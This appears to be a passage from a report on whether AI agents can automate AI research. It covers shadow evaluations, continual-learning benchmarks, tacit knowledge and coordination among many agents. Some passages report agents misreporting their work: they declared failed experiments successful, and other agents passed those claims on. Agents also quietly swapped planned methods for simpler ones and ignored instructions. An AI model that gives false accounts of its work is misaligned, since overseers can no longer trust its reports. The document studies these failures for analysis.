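Kirgis and colleagues tested that kind of judgement with "shadow evaluations". An agent works on the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

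Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 for inference and a separate budget for chips, with no hints about promising approaches.

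The graders gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to the graders' own early ideas. The agents went wrong later, when they dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining 110 hours. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which the grader Viet Nguyen called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The instructions required a paper, though, so the agent could not simply report that it had failed. Both agents also lost track of instructions as the days went by and finished with more than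 half of their inference budget unspent.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

This is weak evidence that models can judge research better than they can do it. With a reliable AI judge, developers could use its verdicts as the missing score and train models on open-ended research. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviewer was also more lenient than the experts, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers they rejected outright.

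Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the grades were so low that a modest bias would not have changed the verdict. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find realistic data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

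Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited what the model could do in frontier AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six later models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model can lead the index and still fall short at ordinary professional work. Epoch's tasks are different from writing a conference paper, however, and the newer models might still pass a shadow evaluation.

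It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on questions of this kind. A laboratory might get most of its gains by having agents improve their results on scored tasks while a few people choose the direction. In that case, agents' poor judgement would delay a fully closed loop but would not necessarily delay an acceleration in AI progress.

### Data as an input

Both graders criticised the agents' choice of data. That weakness matters a great deal if the researcher Beren Millidge is right that most algorithmic progress really comes from better data. A model trained on cleaner or better chosen text needs less compute, and the usual measure of algorithmic efficiency counts that gain as algorithmic even if the algorithm hasn't changed.

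The NanoGPT speedrun shows that not all progress comes from better data. Its contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 without changing the source of the training text. However, many of the early gains came from techniques already known elsewhere, and results for such a small model may not hold for large ones. Fixing the data also limits what the contest can reveal about automated research because, if Millidge is right, improving the data is the most productive part of the job.

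Cunningham and colleagues describe a related disagreement over whether data will run short. Several researchers, including Millidge, argue that a lack of good data could hold back capability. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets a model learn more from the same data. If so, a fixed stock of data need not stop recursive self-improvement, though this applies only to skills that the data already covers.

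AI can supply some of the missing data by filtering and labeling far more text than people could read, and by generating new examples. Generated examples are most useful where checking an answer is easier than producing one, as in mathematics and programming. A developer can have a model attempt a problem many times, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. Without a reliable check, the next model would also learn from the mistakes. A shortage of good tests therefore also limits the supply of training data.

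### Why testing is getting harder

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon", which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026 and warned that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones.

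Longer tasks are expensive because people have to do them too. At the wage of $150 an hour that METR used for NanoGPT, one attempt by a person at a task that takes a month of work costs about $24,000. A benchmark needs many tasks, preferably with several attempts at each. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every few months, so will the cost of each attempt.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data. METR's method treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact, leaves out failed attempts, and uses rough estimates for tasks that nobody completed. Counting the failures raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their doubling time changed by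 less than 10% in every version, so METR's trend is much more reliable than its estimate of what any one model can do. The trend itself could still be off if more skilled people did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

A benchmark may also differ from the work it is meant to represent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on internal use. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting between scales and from differences in how the companies define a task. But a forecast of automated research based on the longer horizons could be far too early.

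Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but they need expert graders. Each shadow evaluation took days of a specialist's time, and a laboratory can't repeat that for every change an agent proposes. Models could ease the shortage by designing tests themselves, and METR included this among its new tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers scored the models' evaluations and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, agents can run far more tests than people can but still depend on people to decide what to test.

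## Memory and institutional knowledge

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could repair their own machines, but they lost track of their instructions within six days. A research programme lasts for years, and each experiment builds on earlier findings. In a human laboratory, staff carry much of that knowledge from one project to the next. An agent starts a new task with what its model learned in training and whatever text its harness supplies.

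### Four stores of knowledge

A laboratory that uses agents keeps knowledge in its models' context windows, in external notes, in the models' weights and in the organisation as a whole.

The context window is the text a model can attend to at once. It holds the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of its actions, and it grows with every step. Any part of this text can affect the next word, so the model doesn't have to search it, but models often overlook details in a long context. When the window fills up, the harness usually replaces older text with a summary, and the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out. It loses the rest when the session ends. A successor model can start from the same text if someone saved it and it fits in the successor's context window.

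External notes include experiment logs, code, configuration files and lessons that an agent writes for itself. They outlast the agent's session, and a new model can read them immediately, but they go out of date. An agent also has to search them and copy the relevant passages into its context window, so a note helps only if the agent looks for it and sees why it matters.

A model uses its weights, the parameters that training adjusts, at every step without having to search them, but nobody can look up a single fact in them or easily correct it. Researchers have known since 1989 that further training can also badly damage earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A successor trained from scratch starts with none of the old weights, though developers can pass on some of the knowledge by training it on the old model's output.

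Institutional knowledge is what an organisation knows collectively, including what it tried that failed and what nobody wrote down. People build it by working together, and mostly find what they need by asking the right colleague. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people cannot fully put into words. An organisation loses this knowledge when people leave or stop practising, and passes it on by having newcomers work alongside experienced staff.

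Continual learning means improving with experience while keeping useful earlier knowledge. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of this ability in agents, describes it with a single rule:

(new weights, new notes) = U(old weights, old notes, experience)

In most working agents, the weights stay fixed and only the notes change, where "notes" means everything the agent retains outside its weights. Under the definition used here, recursive self-improvement requires a change that improves the agent's learning procedure, so better notes alone do not qualify. For example, an agent that records why a training run failed has added to its notes, but finding a better way to learn from failed runs would improve its learning procedure.

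### Why lost experience could slow the loop

Frontier research depends on experience that nobody has written down, such as which odd readings early in a training run signal trouble. Researchers retain that experience and get better at choosing what to try, while agents with fixed weights keep only their notes. The agents therefore repeat work that has already failed and misjudge what to do next. Running more of them doesn't help much, because they all start with the same gaps. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly expects the final bottleneck to be time to run experiments and the intuition of the best few researchers, because their skill lies in making many ideas work together rather than in optimising a single score.

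The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case about continual learning in June 2025, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, for instance by tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models about 5 out of 10 at these tasks and found that they did not improve, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things and learning from them.

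Models improve within a session once a user has corrected a few of their paragraphs, but they lose that understanding when the session ends. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. No student would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. Summaries of a session preserve only part of what the model learned. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code would often undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

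*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that models without continual learning could still transform the economy, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do. A laboratory could likewise divide research into short, well-documented tasks. Patel also accepts that text summaries work better in software engineering than elsewhere, because so much of the work is already text. AI research is far more like software engineering than like playing the saxophone, so Patel's argument about continual learning is weaker for recursive self-improvement than for most office jobs. The Claude Code example suggests that AI research is not completely exempt, however, because that example comes from programming.

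Lost experience always slows research, but it weakens the acceleration only if the wasted share of effort grows. If agents always spend 30% of their effort on repeated or misguided work, and λ, the exponent on research labour, is 0.6, progress is about 19% slower, but the condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not change. If instead the laboratory's records become harder to use as they accumulate, so that the useful share of effort shrinks by a tenth with each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, the total elasticity falls by about 0.09. That is enough to lower it from 1.05, at which progress accelerates, to 0.96, at which the acceleration fades. Nobody appears to have measured whether the wasted share is constant or growing.

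### What agents retained in 2026

To separate learning from general ability, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared each system with itself. The system worked through a series of related problems with access to its earlier experience, and then tackled the same problems starting fresh each time. They measured the difference as a share of the possible improvement:

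gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (highest possible score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%.

The problems came from six fields, including programming, forecasting and poker. In one series, an agent answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names. It scored higher if it needed fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the database changed, and some of what the agent had learned was no longer true.

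Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window performed best, with a gain of 25.4%. Claude Code with the same model came second, with 23.9%. The benchmark also tested Codex, which, like Claude Code, condenses its history automatically as the conversation grows. The other systems were a notepad that the agent maintains itself and two dedicated memory systems, Mem0 and ACE. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, while ACE keeps an evolving playbook of lessons.

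| Model | Full history in context | Notepad | Dedicated memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | none reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% (Mem0), 8.6% (ACE) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | none reported |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. In their results, it outperformed ACE, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini, though within the margin of error. Keeping the full history is also impossible once it outgrows the context window. The series they tested contained only tens of problems, far fewer than years of research would produce.

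More notes can even make an agent worse. Systems in the benchmark often stuck with early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes another study in which a model repeatedly condensed and rewrote its notes. The notes helped at first, but as the rewriting continued, the agent eventually did worse than it would have with no memory. If that holds for research agents, a long-running loop needs a way to correct and discard notes as well as store them.

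*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, uses 120 longer professional tasks, each made up of five linked assignments. An agent has to pass one assignment to reach the next. With one chance to revise each failed assignment, the best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

These low scores alone are weak evidence about memory. An agent with no memory problem and a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish about 24% of the tasks and pass about 46% of the assignments, almost exactly what Opus 5 achieved. Measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a second run that wipes the agent's memory before each task, and *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that it lacks one. It does show that the harness affects scores. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed 28.2% of assignments on average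 and OpenClaw passed 16.8%, though the two harnesses differ in more than how they handle memory.

Both benchmarks kept the models' weights fixed, so they don't test whether agents could learn by updating their weights. Neither included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. In a December 2025 update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicted that laboratories would probably release an early form of continual learning in 2026 but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

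### Four attempts at autonomous research

Research projects change direction as they go, unlike benchmark tasks, which are fixed. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI systems take four machine learning ideas from a proposal towards a finished paper. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro developed the ideas, planned the experiments and judged the results. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the code and drafted the paper. The agents used a shared folder of files as their memory.

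| Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cooperating with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi | Failed during execution: the code was a simplified prototype, and the model kept returning to an outdated software library |
| Adding a planning method to a model that simulates an uncertain environment | Failed at evaluation: the coding agent dropped the planning method, and the test was too easy to distinguish old from new |
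| Training such a simulator to match an image model's perception instead of exact pixels | Failed at evaluation: the standard method used for comparison scored 95% below its established level |
| Detecting attempts to get round a model's safeguards from inconsistencies in its answers | Succeeded as a paper: the method did not work, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the negative result |

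Lost context caused problems, but Trehan and Chopra list it as a main one only for the attempt that succeeded. In general, coding agents invented new settings instead of using the planned ones, and called functions incorrectly because they had lost track of code written earlier. A draft paper read like a list of experiments because the agent had consulted recent files and lost the original idea. Trehan and Chopra added a permanent settings file and had the agent write a log after each session. This helped until there were so many files that they needed managing too.

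The three failures happened mainly because the agents replaced methods that proved difficult with simpler ones, and often ignored instructions in favour of software and data formats common in their training data. Some of this happened during long tasks, so weak memory may also have contributed.

The third project also shows how a colleague's experience can help. Trehan and Chopra described the idea to an author of a paper that had inspired it. The author replied that this was "one of the first things" they had tried, and that such methods can miss fine details needed for control. The agent had listed a similar risk but had no way to find out that someone had already run into it. A new member of that research group could have learned this in a short conversation.

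Four projects, with one or two runs each and no controlled comparison, cannot show how common each failure is. The models also date from 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues' tests of Claude Opus 4.8 suggest newer models have improved more at coding than at remembering and judging.

### Unwritten knowledge in human organisations

Sociologists and economists have studied how technologies pass from one group to another. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. None of the scientists Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. They learned through visits, phone calls and exchanges of staff, and often had to go back for more help after a first attempt failed.

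Collins explained one cause in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the electrode would be too long, and its inductance, which opposes changes in current, would stop the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and would have built one too.

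The laboratories that passed on the design did not fully understand it either. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly into shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that sharing this information would have saved about six months and £2,000.

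Some of the missing knowledge could have been written down. Scientists withheld details from competitors, and a member of the original Canadian laboratory said that an article always proved its authors had built the device but never enabled anyone else to build one. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but one laboratory that tried to follow it began by phoning the authors.

The distinction matters for AI because better records can capture knowledge that people merely neglected to write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's broader definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argue that if designers stopped work without training successors, the world would in a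 qualified sense have uninvented the bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives historical evidence for the role of know-how. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb design. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, although several British scientists had worked on the American project. Part of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the comparison overstates the role of know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that a team prepared to take short cuts could build a crude weapon fairly quickly. But American designers with simulation programs of up to a million lines insisted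 that they still needed human judgement.

Organisations can also lose knowledge while they are still using it. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) examines the labour used to build each of the 250 Lockheed L-1011 airliners produced between 1970 and 1984. Aircraft makers usually expect labour per plane to fall by about 20% each time total output doubles. Labour per L-1011 had fallen to about a sixth of its initial level by the 112th plane, but then it rose again. Production had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Lockheed laid off workers when production fell and often had to train new ones when it recovered.

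Benkard found that experience in building a plane depreciated over time and transferred only partly to new versions, such as one with a shorter fuselage. Benkard could not separate what individual workers forgot from what the company lost when workers left.

An AI laboratory can copy a training program exactly, including details whose importance nobody understands, whereas a group in Britain built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser and it failed. The laboratory also keeps its files when staff leave. But its written records, like the laser builders' articles, omit details that the writers didn't think were important. And what it learned from training one model may apply only partly to the next, just as experience building one version of the L-1011 only partly carried over to another.

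### A laboratory without its staff

Suppose a leading AI laboratory replaced all its staff at once with equally able newcomers but kept every file, chip and model. If the files contained everything the former staff knew, the newcomers could continue the work as soon as they had read them.

They could immediately run the existing training program to produce roughly the same model again, and use the models they already had to explain the code. The program would still contain any equivalent of the laser builders' metal frame, even if nobody could say what that part was for.

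The newcomers' difficulties would start when they tried to improve something. A strange setting in the code might be essential or left over from an abandoned project. A promising result in the logs might be real or caused by a bug that everyone on the old team knew about. To find out, the newcomers would have to repeat their predecessors' experiments. Their lack of experience would therefore increase the demand for experiment compute, which may already be the scarcest input.

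Agents start each task much like new staff, with ability and files but no experience of the work. New staff would gain that experience within months or years. An agent with fixed weights can make up for the lack of it only through what it reads, and it may have to read the same material again for every task.

To measure how much a project's records help later research, a laboratory could give one group of agents the complete archive of an old project, give another group only the final code, and count the experiments each needs to reach the next improvement. Comparing both groups with the original staff would show how much useful knowledge the archive lacks.

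### Reading, recording and copying

Agents may need less unwritten knowledge than people do because they can read every log. The laser builders had only a few short articles to work from, and no new employee reads a company's whole archive, but a large group of agents could read one in days.

Getting the right passage to the agent that needs it is harder. In *Continual Learning Exam*, Opus 5 processed about 520 million tokens over the 120 tasks. A context window of a million tokens would hold about 0.2% of that. Agents reread much of the same text at each step, but even if nine tenths of the total were repetition, the window would hold only about 2% of the rest. Agents therefore have to rely on search and summaries, which showed weaknesses in the memory experiments.

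A second advantage is that agents record their work by default. People seldom write about failures. Trehan and Chopra quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who observe that published mathematics hardly ever discusses why an obvious strategy fails. They think this helps explain why models are overconfident in existing methods. When agents do the research, the harness can save every command, result and dead end. Developers can then train the next model on these records, so that it holds the experience in its weights and doesn't need to search for it in notes. As agents take over more of the work, a smaller share of a laboratory's knowledge should therefore go unrecorded.

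But the records have to be true. Trehan and Chopra's agents declared success when experiments had plainly failed, and other agents then repeated the claim because they read the reports instead of the raw data. A model trained on such reports would learn to make the same mistakes. Training on records also delays their benefit until the next model is ready. If agents run all the experiments, the people who still choose the direction of research may lose the practical experience behind their judgement.

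AI laboratories can copy an agent that has been briefed on a project, an advantage that human organisations lack. If the briefing takes 200 hours of work, a laboratory can make ten thousand copies for the same 200 hours, whereas briefing ten thousand new employees would take two million hours. The copies never retire, and the laboratory can save the briefed agent and restart it years later. This prevents the kind of forgetting that Lockheed suffered when it laid off experienced workers.

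Patel thinks continual learning, now a bottleneck, could greatly speed up AI progress because models can be copied. Models could combine what all their copies learn in different jobs, so a model that learned as people do might quickly become superintelligent without better algorithms. But combining experience is harder than copying it, because each copy learns different things once it starts work. If the copies share notes, each has more to search, and if developers train one model on everything the copies learn, they risk catastrophic forgetting. Every copy also inherits any mistake in the original briefing.

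Knowledge saved by copying an agent can still become outdated. A saved agent may remember how to train last year's model, but some of those lessons will not apply to a new design with different data or many more chips. If the self-improvement loop speeds up, the laboratory will replace designs more often and have less time to learn about each one.

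## Coordination among many agents and people

A laboratory that makes ten thousand copies of a briefed agent won't get ten thousand times the research. Some copies will run the same experiment, some will wait for another's result, and many may need a decision from the same person. These losses usually grow with the size of the team.

### Faster workers and more workers

Doubling a researcher's speed is better than hiring a second researcher. Someone who works twice as fast takes the same steps in half the time. Two people can halve the time only if they can divide the work into parts that don't depend on each other. The exponent λ in Jones's research equation, also called the parallelisation exponent, measures how much a laboratory loses by adding people instead of speed. If its researchers become *s* times as fast and *n* times as numerous, then:

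effective labour = *s* × *n*^λ

If λ is 0.5, having 100 times as many researchers increases effective labour only 10 times, while making researchers 100 times faster increases it 100 times, provided that everything they wait for speeds up too.

With the same λ, Davidson and Houlden's scenario of 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, is equivalent to about 164 times the original labour, ignoring any shortage of chips. Using the same thinking capacity to run 900 copies per researcher at human speed would be equivalent to only 30 times the original labour.

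The exponent also helps determine whether gains compound. Erdil and colleagues' estimates for computer chess imply a λ of about 0.4 and a β of about 0.48. If a fully automated laboratory with those values used every efficiency gain to run more copies, its total elasticity would be 0.92 and its progress would fade. If it could instead use all of those gains to speed up both thinking and experiments, the total would be 1.52 and progress would accelerate. Real laboratories fall between these cases, because a more efficient model needs less compute per copy and often runs faster, but some experiments still take as long as before.

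Nobody appears to have measured λ for AI researchers, and guesses vary widely. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from a laboratory whose algorithms gain 400% in efficiency a year and considers what many more automated researchers might add. Its scenarios of 4,000%, 800% and 480% annual gains correspond to a λ of 1, 0.3 and 0.08 if the number of automated researchers rises tenfold in each. The essay describes the highest figure as unlikely.

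Some features of AI agents should raise λ. Agents can read one another's complete logs, and they have no career reason to hide failed ideas. Most teams of agents have cooperated only because their prompts told them to, but Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train models to cooperate.

Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas, which lowers λ. In one example from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In another trial, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although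 they could have warned one another. If the hundredth agent has the same ideas as the first 99, it adds little to a search for better algorithms. Human researchers differ naturally, while a laboratory can try to make its agents differ by varying their instructions or using several models.

### Serial steps and communication links

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, then:

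overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

If 90% of the work runs 20 times faster, the whole runs only 6.9 times faster, and the unchanged 10% takes up 69% of the new total time. Even if the 90% took no time, the whole would run only ten times faster.

Some steps stay slow because each needs the result of the previous one. FormaTheoria, a system from a team led by Tsinghua University, translates mathematical proofs into code that a computer can check. One of its proofs contains 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependent statements has 458 levels, according to the Chinese news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). If every statement took equally long, an unlimited number of agents could finish at most about 66 times faster than one agent. In practice, working in parallel sped up the work by a factor of 4.2. The system ran independent tasks in parallel, but when changes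 could affect the whole project, it made them one at a time.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, pointed out that communication adds to a team's work. If everyone on a team of *n* workers has to coordinate with everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links between them, so ten workers have 45 links and a thousand have 499,500. Brooks's law, from his book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), is that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers. Copying an AI agent that has already been briefed avoids most of this training, but it does not reduce the number of links.

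A hierarchy removes most of the links. A thousand agents with one leader need only 999, but the leader must then deal with the others one at a time, which would take nearly 17 hours at one minute each. With a manager for every ten workers and further managers above them, nobody has more than ten subordinates. However, a message between two distant workers may now pass through five managers, each of whom may shorten it or leave out something important.

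Even small groups of agents can fail to combine what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which person to hire. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, and the facts they needed to choose correctly were divided among them. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

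A shared record of tasks and results lets workers coordinate with fewer messages. They still have to avoid overwriting one another's work, and everyone can see a mistake once it is in the record.

### When teams do better than one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one design, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both.

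| Task | Worst team design, compared with one agent | Best team design, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The average effect was close to zero. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could study a company's filings while others looked into regulation and operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft, however, required a few steps in a fixed order, which one agent could have completed in three turns. The teams split these steps among different agents and used much of their budget on messages about them.

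Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will exceed that rate on more of today's tasks, although laboratories will presumably also give them harder ones.

The largest of these teams had only four agents, and the newest models were from 2025. Because the budget was fixed, the study shows only whether to divide a given amount of computing among several agents. A laboratory might spend much more to finish sooner, but Kim and colleagues did not measure that tradeoff.

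*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested larger teams of agents on building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, total token use grew faster than the number of agents. This result covers only token use, so a bigger team might still have finished earlier or produced a better application.

How agents work together can matter as much as how many there are. In Anthropic's security test, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for vulnerabilities in 15 software projects. They found 266 using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But the separate agents were restricted to the core code, and about half of the team's finds were outside it. Within the core code, the two approaches used about as many tokens per vulnerability. Only 12 finds were common to both, so using both approaches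 uncovered more vulnerabilities than either did alone.

Searching for vulnerabilities is easy to divide, because missing one does not spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic also asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together in 12 hours. As teams using the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 grew, they merged a much smaller share of their proposed changes into the common code, often because the changes conflicted. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing their teammates' files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. But all the games were bad, and giving the teams a chief executive or fixed roles made little difference.

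The software company Cursor found a larger effect from organisation. It had two teams of agents write the database program SQLite from scratch, with the same models and time limit but different rules for working together. With the model Grok 4.5, the new team passed 80% of a hidden set of tests in four hours, while Cursor had to stop the old team within two hours. The old team made more than 70,000 conflicting changes and the new one fewer than 1,000, according to *Cursor Agent Swarms*. The old team also wrote over six times as much code. One problem was that two of its agents would build the same thing, so the new rules required planners to record their decisions where others could see them.

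A laboratory can therefore raise the parallelisation exponent without changing the model, by organising its agents better, and it can have agents test new ways of organising. Cursor's comparison gives no estimate of the exponent, though, because it varied the rules and not the number of agents.

### A thousand agents on one proof

The most impressive work by large teams in 2026 was formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents took 11 days to write it in the proof-checking language Lean, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

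Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on, and separate files let many agents work without editing the same text. A researcher occasionally told them what to do first.

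In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second attempt by 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me and with no researcher directing them. One agent led and 999 helped. They claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database, and finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team.

The second team also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of extra agents. The first team wrote about 6 billion tokens, or 23 million an hour, and the second wrote a third as many, at about 70 million an hour. The second team was therefore about nine times as fast, with a factor of three from writing more per hour and another from needing to write less. It had a thousand agents to the first team's few dozen but produced only three times as much text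 per hour, which suggests that many agents were waiting, perhaps for Lean to check a proof or for a statement to become ready.

A month earlier, the company Axiom Math had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages and took about a hundred mathematicians decades. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The formalisation has 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, one of which required a different proof of an important theorem. People played a larger part than in the second Fermat run. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and show the initial blueprint they gave the agents.

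These projects show that large teams of agents can complete long, intricate work, but formalisation suits them unusually well. An agent can rely on a theorem that another agent proved without reading the proof, because Lean has checked it. The statement of each theorem also defines exactly what one agent must deliver and what the others may assume. And mathematicians had already found the proofs, so the task was known to be possible. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

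AI research can rarely be divided so cleanly. One successful training run does not prove that a change helps, and gains from different changes can overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. If ten agents each find a real improvement, there are 45 pairs of improvements, and any pair may work badly together. Somebody has to test the combination after the separate results are available.

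Engineering is closer to formalisation. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, without active human intervention. The work cost $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux kernel, which is a demanding test. Kernels for AI chips and much of a laboratory's infrastructure have similarly clear tests. Large teams could probably do that share of the work quickly, and the remaining work would then limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

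### Cheating that spreads

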